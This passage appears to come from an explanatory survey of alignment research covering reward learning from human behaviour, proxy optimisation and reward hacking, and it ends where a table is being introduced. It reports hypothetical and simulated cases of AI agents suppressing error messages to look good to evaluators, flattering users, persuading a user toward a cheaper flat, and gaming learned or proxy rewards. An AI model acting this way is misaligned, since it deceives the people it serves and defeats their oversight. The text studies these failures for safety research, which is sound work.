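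| Makes the same moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Neither good nor bad |
| Pursues the opposite of any goal, with the same skill and the same blind spot for bishops | Losing is good | A rare success |

In the last row, the player wants to lose but is so bad at it that she usually plays good moves. The planner that ignores its reward can be paired with any reward function, so the data don't rule any out. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) on how badly a machine can do when it can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its shortfall from the best achievable result at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

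### Why simplicity does not help

Most of these explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, and argue in three steps that preferring simpler pairs leads to the wrong ones.

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. That takes one short instruction, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy π. A contrived pair such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does, then take the action with the highest reward" adds only a line or two to that program, so it is among the simplest explanations available.

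The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is longer. It has to specify how often the player overlooks a bishop, how much worse she gets when short of time, and every other bias. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that between cultures, within them, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with evidence from psychology but leave it as a conjecture. The case of the player who wants to lose doesn't depend on the conjecture. Her pair is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether the player wants to win.

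The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair as a single symbol, but they would already have to know which pair that is. Counting running time as well as length doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the sensible pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three crudest pairs, but not mixtures of them.

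Knowing how a person thinks might help us tell their values apart from their mistakes and false beliefs. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, and want the money, or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that he will probably win, and want to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, although the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read which calculation she ran, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it. The variables in a human brain aren't labelled, so we can't read her calculation this way.

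People nevertheless judge each other's aims and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone. The impossibility result therefore applies only to a learner that assumes nothing about people's rationality, and every working IRL method makes some assumption about it.

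### Assuming, modelling or learning the mistakes

A learner could assume that people are reliable in easy cases. If the chess player nearly always takes a checkmate that is one move away, the learner can reasonably conclude that she wants to win, and then use her other moves to identify her mistakes. But if she is letting her young nephew win, she will pass up those checkmates, and the learner will draw the wrong conclusion from the positions it relies on most.

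Another approach is to write known biases into the behavioural model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In their simplest version of discounting, an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If both offers are 30 days further off, she compares 3.2 with 3.4 and prefers to wait for the $110, but she changes her mind when the $100 becomes available.

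In the main example, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A standard model would have to treat part of her route as noise. The richer model can infer that she prefers the café but failed to foresee the temptation, and that her preference for the café is not very strong, since otherwise she would have resisted. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. If Beth's route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The model assigns a probability to each of these possibilities.

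Evans and colleagues then gave the model three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model put the probability that the traveller preferred the café at 59 per cent, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent (give or take 7 points) thought the traveller preferred the café, so they may have been evenly split. Because the traveller was invented, this comparison tests whether the model agrees with human judges, not whether either is right. The judges supply the normative assumptions, and Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

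Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. A learner that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

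Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of the twelve also acted with Boltzmann noise. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator planned by predicting behaviour from a map and a set of rewards. They could then use the network to find the rewards that best explained what a demonstrator did.

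In one version, the learner was trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and inferred the rewards for 1,000 more. In another, no rewards were given, but the network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner. This training builds in the assumption that people are close to rational. The table shows how much reward an agent earned by acting on each method's inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. It also shows how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

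| Method | Reward, average over 12 demonstrators | Reward, perfect demonstrator | Actions predicted, perfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near perfect | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
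| The same without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planning calculation in place of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

Learning the demonstrators' biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues thought this gain was much smaller than the loss from planning with an inexact network. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation usually earned over 95 per cent. With noise, the exact calculation did much worse, earning under 9 per cent for two of the demonstrators, so its overall average was below that of both learned planners.

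The network was inexact because of the limits of 2019 technology, but the 2.6 per cent has a more fundamental cause. Without the assumption of near-rationality, the learner predicted actions better than any other method but learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It is therefore not clear that a better network would help. This finding is also a reason not to judge a learned reward by how well it predicts behaviour.

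### Which errors a model survives

If some error in the behavioural model is unavoidable, we need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this a precise meaning. Let g be the true process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, and f the process that the learner assumes. The person's true reward R* produces the behaviour g(R*), and with unlimited data the learner settles on some reward R̂ that would have produced the same behaviour under its own assumption:

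f(R̂) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f can account for any behaviour that g produces, and that the learner would find a reward equivalent to R* if f were correct. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

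Skalse and Abate worked out how a person's behaviour can differ from each of three standard models without making the inferred reward wrong. The maximum causal entropy model in the last row assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
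|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None; the ranking is not recoverable even without error |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong noise level β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The results in the middle column are fairly encouraging for the Boltzmann model, because people's real errors may not follow its formula. The model can handle a person who occasionally lapses. But it assumes that people choose the best action most often, and this is false of an example Evans and colleagues mention, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

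None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about how actions change the world. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct ranking, but they could not check this because their definition could only classify rewards as equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced that definition with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that, however small the error in the discount factor, the learner is not guaranteed to get closer than 0.5 to the true reward function.

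Potential shaping causes this problem. Suppose Ana discounts each step by 0.90 and the assistant assumes 0.91. The assistant's data can't exclude a reward function that adds 910 for going to a viewing and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it, because at 0.91 the two cancel: 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. At Ana's true rate they add up to 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10, as much as she gets from moving into a flat. With a potential a hundred times larger, the total would be 1,000. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that the guarantee fails whichever rate the assistant later plans with.

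The same holds when either the learner or the person is wrong about the probabilities of an action's outcomes. If Ana thinks that landlords reject nearly everyone, she may not apply for a flat she loves. If an assistant has the true acceptance rate and assumes that she knows it too, it will infer that she doesn't want the flat. Current methods can allow for mistaken beliefs if somebody supplies them, but as Rawat and Rust describe the field in 2026, it still assumes that people maximise expected reward given what they believe.

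A third theorem concerns small errors of any kind in the observed policy, including those from a finite sample. Under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, two policies can be as similar as you like and yet come from rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders. For example, someone who favours flat A by a hundredth of a point picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who favours flat B by as much picks A 49.75 per cent of the time. This example also suggests some caution about the theorem. Its measure of distance between rewards ignores scale, so it counts confusing these two people as a complete reversal, although the mistake would matter little to either of them.

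These are worst-case results, so one contrived pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. The guarantee might return if we could rule out people with extremely strong feelings about entering and leaving viewings. Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the candidates this way, for instance to simple reward functions, but this works only if the true reward is among those that remain. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them. In the worst case, a small error in the model can produce a large error in the reward, but nobody has shown that it typically does.

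### Options that were never available

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. Suppose Ana's favourite flat has a garden, but it was let before she saw the listing. She chooses between a basement and a studio, and takes the basement 73 per cent of the time. If the assistant assumes the garden flat was also available, it treats her as having turned that flat down every time. The best-fitting score for the garden flat under the Boltzmann formula then falls without limit, so the assistant ranks her favourite last.

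Leaving out an option she did have can be less harmful. Under the formula, the odds of her choosing one flat over another don't depend on what else is on offer. So if the assistant overlooks a third flat, it will still correctly estimate the gap between the other two from the occasions when she chose one of them. People don't always follow the formula, as the dinner guest with the last apple shows.

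Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such errors in 2020. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, they found that assuming the wrong set of options can in some cases be catastrophic. The garden flat example shows how that could happen even if Ana is entirely rational.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, the person usually judges somebody else's behaviour and may not see all of it. For example, an evaluator may read an AI agent's final report but not the thousands of lines of output behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what a reward model learns from such judgements. It assumes that the evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares options by their expected value under that belief, with Boltzmann noise. Under these assumptions, standard RLHF learns how good the behaviour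 looks to the evaluator.

One of their examples involves an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the installation works half the time. Working software is worth 10, and skipping the job is worth 0. A failure is worth −5 if there is an error message and −8 if the agent has suppressed the message. The agent can skip the job, install openly, or install while suppressing errors. On average, these options are worth 0, 2.5 and 1, so it should install openly.

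When the log is empty, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent skipped the job or hid a failure. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 25 per cent, an empty log looks worth −2 to her. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 on average, more than the 2.5 for installing openly, so training will teach the agent to suppress errors. If she puts the chance above 62.5 per cent, installing openly appears better. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of their own version, the agent switched behaviours at the threshold they had calculated.

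Would it help to know exactly what the evaluator believes? Suppose she puts the chance at 50 per cent and the developers know it. Her feedback tells them that an empty log is worth −4, but this is only the average of skipping and a hidden failure. All three of these reward functions would lead her to give identical feedback:

| Value of no attempt | Value of a hidden failure | Skip | Install openly | Suppress errors |
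|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | **0** | **2.5** | **1** |
| −8 | 0 | **−8** | **2.5** | **5** |
| 6 | −14 | **6** | **2.5** | **−2** |

Any of the three actions can come out best, depending on which reward function the learner happens to select. Lang and colleagues proved that, in general, the differences left undetermined are the changes to the reward that keep the expected value of everything the evaluator might see the same. Unlike ordinary potential shaping, these changes can alter the best policy.

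When the evaluator's beliefs leave no such gap, Lang and colleagues proved that a small error in modelling them causes only a small error in the inferred values. They also ran simulations in four settings. Standard RLHF missed the best action in all four, while a learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, their theory had predicted that the data would not be enough to identify the evaluator's values, and they attributed the success to luck.

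The incentive to look good follows from arithmetic. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. If RLHF selects a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better, the evaluator must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the best one. Lang and colleagues call a policy that looks better through greater overestimation "deceptive inflation". The definition doesn't require intent from the agent. Flattering answers from deployed chatbots could arise in a similar way, when users can judge a reply's tone more easily than its accuracy.

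When the policy reduces underestimation but performs worse as a result, they call it "overjustification". For example, a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour explaining. The supervisor is better informed, but the student is worse off. An agent can do the same by filling a log with detail that nobody wants, in case an evaluator takes a lack of output to mean that it did no work.

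### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent an evaluator's belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each one is present, because she doesn't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. They assume that she values what happened by a weighted sum of its features, and that her feedback is the same sum applied to the features she believes are present.

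The paper uses a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought it had done so when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong movement. Suppose an evaluator gives 4 points to a video in which the hand only hovers, because she believes it grasped the ball and damaged nothing. She gives another video 1 point, believing that the hand grasped the ball but damaged the table. If we know what she believed, we can infer that grasping is worth 4 and damage −3. The first video should therefore get 0 instead of 4.

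If she had believed that nothing was damaged in any of the videos, her scores would have contained no information about damage. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity of this kind remains. One sufficient condition is that every combination of features possible in the environment can be produced by adding and scaling the combinations she would believe she was seeing across everything she could be shown. Ana's comparisons had to meet the same requirement, but here it applies to the evaluator's beliefs about what she sees.

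Nobody has a list of the features a real evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré relax the condition. The developers' model only has to "cover" the true one, meaning it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. This holds if there is a linear translation from the model's features to the evaluator's that also respects the evaluator's beliefs. If the covering model is complete, it can replace the true one.

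They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large neural networks, which researchers can already partly translate into concepts that people recognise. They have not tested this. It could fail if the representations leave out something the evaluator cares about, and the guarantee always depends on knowing her beliefs well enough to cover them.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

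A learner that can't be sure of the reward could take that uncertainty into account when it acts. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and a machine as partners in a game. Both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine assigns a probability to each candidate reward and updates these probabilities as the person acts. The machine therefore has a reason to ask before doing anything that would be terrible under a plausible candidate, and the person has a reason to choose actions that help the machine learn the reward.

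But the machine still needs a behavioural model to interpret what the person does, and if that model is wrong, the machine may become certain of something false. Suppose it considers two possibilities about the smoker who wishes to quit, that the person prefers smoking by 1 point or that they prefer not smoking by 1 point. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each cigarette multiplies the odds that the person prefers smoking by e, about 2.7, and each refusal divides them by e. If the odds start even and the person smokes on 8 of 10 occasions, the odds rise to e⁶, or about 400 to 1. After 100 occasions at the same rate, they are e⁶⁰ to 1. The machine then has no reason to ask the person which they prefer, and may start buying cigarettes for them.

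Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences shouldn't always obey. Armstrong and Mindermann point out the downside, which is that such a robot would take control away from the person. They cite the paper for the general danger of making disastrous decisions with high confidence.

They also describe how a machine might exploit its own uncertainty. Suppose an assistant is 99 per cent sure that Ana's present wishes are what count, and gives a 1 per cent chance that what counts is whatever she would want after the assistant had influenced her. Serving her present wishes would be worth 10. Persuading her to love the cheapest flat in town would be worth 9.95 by her present wishes and 20 by her new ones, or about 10.05 on average, so the assistant would persuade her.

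A wider range of candidates would help with the smoker. It could include the possibility that the person wants to quit but gives in to temptation 73 per cent of the time. Each cigarette is exactly as likely under this candidate as under a real preference for smoking, so watching the person would never change the odds between the two. The machine would therefore still have a reason to ask the person. To learn anything from the answer, it would need an assumption about when people's statements are a better guide to their values than their habits are.

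## Theory: optimising an objective that leaves something out

Ana's assistant eventually has to act on some objective, and that objective will probably be wrong in some respect. The harm this does depends partly on how hard the assistant pursues the objective. If the assistant puts too much weight on gardens, it can't do much harm while choosing among five flats, but if it persuades builders to put up whatever scores well, it may end up with flats that nobody had in mind when they wrote the objective.

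### What happens to the missing features

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by n features and assume that a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function c rises with every feature. Each feature also has a minimum value. The person's true utility depends on all n features, but the machine gets a proxy that depends on only k of them, and it changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

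At that point every omitted feature is at its minimum. Suppose one were not. The machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

In Ana's case, the limited resource is the rent she can afford. If flats near her mother cost more than similar flats elsewhere, an assistant that gives no weight to nearness will look further away, where the same rent pays for a bigger garden. It will keep looking further away as long as doing so gets her a bigger garden.

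The proof assumes that every feature uses up some of the shared resource. It would fail if a feature used none, or if two features helped each other, as when good insulation makes a flat both warmer and cheaper to heat. The proof also assumes that the machine can trade features off in small amounts. Ana's assistant can only choose among existing flats, which limits the damage. A builder who designed new flats to score well would fit the model more closely.

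Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and none of the four can fall below zero, optimising it gives about 7.1 for each of these two and zero for the others, a total utility of 14.1.

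### When the omission does harm

Driving some features to their minimum isn't necessarily bad, since gains elsewhere may make up for the loss. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when they do, using an example with two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

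The best feasible point is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64. Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The highest possible x is 4.25, which leaves y at 0 and is worth 4.25 in total. One route there from a starting point of (3, 3) is:

| Happiness x | Beauty y | True utility x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

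At first the machine uses spare resources and true utility rises. After that, each gain in happiness (x) reduces beauty (y) by more than the last, and the final quarter of a point of x lowers y by two points. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues saw similar curves, with a rise followed by a fall, when they optimised against a reward model.

Suppose the starting point is instead (2, 2), which is worth 4. Optimising the same proxy leads to the same endpoint, but its value of 4.25 is now an improvement. Whether optimising the proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point as well as the proxy.

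This contrast shows that the condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed, which Neth calls Compactness, is not enough to tell us that optimisation will do harm. Roughly, the condition says that if you go far enough in any direction, you reach states that are either infeasible or very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough. Neth's example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −10, maximising x would end with a total of about −5.7. But beauty can't fall below 0, and for someone who starts at (2, 2), this floor is enough to make the proxy worth using.

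Neth also objects that Compactness excludes reasonable utility functions, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. For instance, replacing x + y with σ(x + y) keeps utility between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Optimising the proxy still leads to the same inferior corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
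- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present state.

Minimal Balance guarantees that the proxy will miss the best outcome. It holds in the example wherever we start, because the best point includes some beauty. Actual Balance guarantees that the machine will eventually make things worse than they were at the start. It holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Changing the utility to σ(x + y) affects neither condition, because Actual Balance depends only on how the states are ranked and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

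Actual Balance nearly states the conclusion, so most of the argument is showing that it holds in a given case. It holds for Ana if she would rather stay where she is than take the best garden her money can buy at the far edge of the city. In that case, the assistant should not pursue gardens without limit. Ana can say which she prefers without giving any numbers, which makes this condition more useful than Compactness.

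Neth also measures how much utility is lost by maximising the proxy. The result has a true utility of 4.25, compared with 6.64 for the best outcome, a loss of about 2.4. It would therefore be worth sacrificing up to 2.4 in utility to find out the true utility function and maximise that instead. Compared with doing nothing, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

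### Changing the proxy or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting a person revise the proxy as the machine works. At each stage, the proxy should include the most sensitive features, meaning those that offer the most utility per unit of cost. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a small increase in x costs four times as much as the same increase in y, so the person should switch the proxy from x to y. True utility then rises until the two features are equally sensitive, at (3.32, 3.32), at which point the person should switch the machine off.

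The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes nothing, so that it lowers an omitted feature only to raise an included one. A machine that might destroy much beauty for a tiny gain in happiness would be too dangerous to run even briefly. Another version of the proposal holds every omitted feature constant while the machine trades the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive one. Under further assumptions about the shape of the utility and cost functions, repeating this step leads to the best feasible state.

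Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything. To choose the right proxy at each stage, they would need to measure every feature at some point and know how much each contributes to true utility. To hold a feature constant, the machine would have to track something nobody can measure.

Neth's alternative is to stop the machine when things start to get worse, which requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. On the route in the table, a person who stopped at the first sign of decline would keep 6.58 of a possible 6.64. But some harms take time to show. Ana may have signed a two-year lease before she realises how seldom she sees her mother. Unrelated events may also lower true utility, or raise it and hide the harm the machine is doing. The remedy also assumes that the people in charge are willing to stop the machine and that it won't prevent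 them from doing so.

### Counting everything and still going wrong

Adding the missing features to the proxy does not remove the problem, because the proxy may still weight them wrongly. The table below shows the outcomes of different weights on happiness and beauty in Neth's example.

| Proxy | Where it is highest | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 2x + y | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
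| 4x + y | (4, 2) | 6.00 |
| 19x + y | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness does little harm here, but a weight of 19 eliminates beauty even though the proxy rewards it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about proxies that rise with every feature people care about. If the set of feasible states is bounded, optimising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, where one feature can improve only at the expense of another. But any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, can be reached by optimising some proxy of this kind. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI agent includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet the agent may still serve as many meals as possible, regardless of whether anyone enjoys them.

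Cross and colleagues also consider value functions that score whole situations. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it with increasing power drives human value to its lowest possible level, however the optimiser works. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. Letting both go straight on is best, one unnecessary turn wastes time, and two turns cause a crash.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
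|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four situations but will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no situation as perfect, a test that lets an agent disagree with them about even one situation can let a catastrophic agent through. With N situations, the permitted disagreement rate would have to be below 1/N, which means no disagreement at all. If people rate m situations as perfect, and their values take at least three levels, the limit rises to (m + 1)/N, because a catastrophic agent would have to underrate every perfect situation as well as overrate the worst one. When situations vary continuously, no limit on the disagreement rate is strict enough, because the agent's value function could match the human one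 everywhere except for a thin spike over the worst outcome.

These theorems prove only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the theorems do not show how likely such proxies are. Suppose an agent misjudges one of the four situations, picked at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. It will choose the crash only if it misjudges the crash and scores it above 0.9, which happens one time in 40.

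But the odds change in a larger search. With 20 switches there are about a million settings. If the agent gives random scores to one setting in a thousand, about 100 settings will wrongly score above 0.9. The highest-scoring setting is then almost certain to be an error, and if most settings cause crashes, it will probably cause one too. This calculation assumes that errors are random, but a trained network's errors have causes and may cluster among settings that matter more or less than most. Cross and colleagues suggest modelling the likelihood of each proxy by assuming that training favours simple functions, but the likelihoods would depend on the programming language used to define simplicity. The same difficulty arose in separating a chess player's goals from her mistakes.

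### Treating means as ends

A learner can make systematic errors by rewarding a means to an end as though it were the end itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

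Their main example has three states, which we can describe using Ana's search. Her reward is 0 for each day she waits for a suitable listing, −1 for a day of viewings and 200 for moving into a flat. When the lease ends, she goes back to waiting. Each day she waits, there is a 1 per cent chance that a viewing comes up. After a viewing, the assistant can either secure the flat or book another viewing. If it always secures the flat, Ana's average reward is about 1.95 a day.

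Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 10 for a viewing instead of −1. Securing flats then scores an average of about 2.1 a day, because there are long waits between successes. Endless viewings score 10 a day, so the assistant books viewings for ever and Ana gets −1 a day, the worst possible average. Potential shaping also gives a bonus for reaching a viewing, but it subtracts the bonus when she leaves, so the assistant can't gain by staying.

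A standard reward learner can make this mistake because people may judge short clips of behaviour by what they expect to happen next. A person may prefer a clip that ends at a viewing because she expects a flat to follow. The usual model assumes that she judges only the rewards within the clip, so it attributes her preference to the viewing itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state, give or take a constant. In the example, optimising this reward leads to endless viewings once a flat is worth slightly more than 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and long-term value, but even a small share of long-term value can cause the failure if the flat is valuable enough and viewings are rare enough.

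An environment is vulnerable when the truly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can visit, as often as it likes, unrewarding states that usually lead to something good. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions, since the player climbs a ladder to get a key that completes the level. When Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in 2018, it stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive–compulsive disorder. A patient who resists washing their hands for a minute is making progress, but a cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever.

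Marklund and colleagues prove a disastrous outcome only for the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends less neatly. A company would also notice if a therapist never got past one minute, and would correct the reward. But Marklund and colleagues worry that the company would then have to keep correcting new rewards with the same kind of flaw.

### When a proxy is hackable

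Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its proxy but does badly by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

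J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy but reduce the true reward. If no pair of policies allows this, improving the proxy never reduces the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is also incomplete, but it is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worth less to the owner.

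That holds only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores the first policy higher, by 1 to 0.9, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, if a robot can choose any probability for each action, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally.

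A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the proxy and the true reward use weights that point in different directions, some small adjustment to those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. The same is true among policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, because there is still room for small adjustments.

With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist. Skalse and colleagues stated that one always exists if at least two policies on the list behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that prefers one of them can only agree with the true reward or reverse it.

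Hackability is a strict standard. A policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, counts against the proxy. Training on the proxy would be very unlikely to find such a policy, so its existence is not a great concern. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

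Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to how people choose proxies. It starts from a base policy representing ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if maximising it can lead to less true reward than the base policy earns.

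In a traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers, and the true aim is to shorten journeys. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximise it, the cars blocked a motorway slip road. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the drivers on the slip road never got onto it. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so their driving had provided no test of the proxy in that situation.

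This suggests penalising a policy for straying from familiar situations. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ,

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy has to stray as far as χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

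RLHF normally uses a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, on the policy's choice of actions. If a new policy spends all its time in a situation that used to take up 1 per cent, the KL divergence between the old and new mixes of situations is only 4.6, whereas χ² is 99. Small changes in action can also add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, slight, seemingly harmless reductions in each insulin dose led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range.

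Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward, with higher numbers better.

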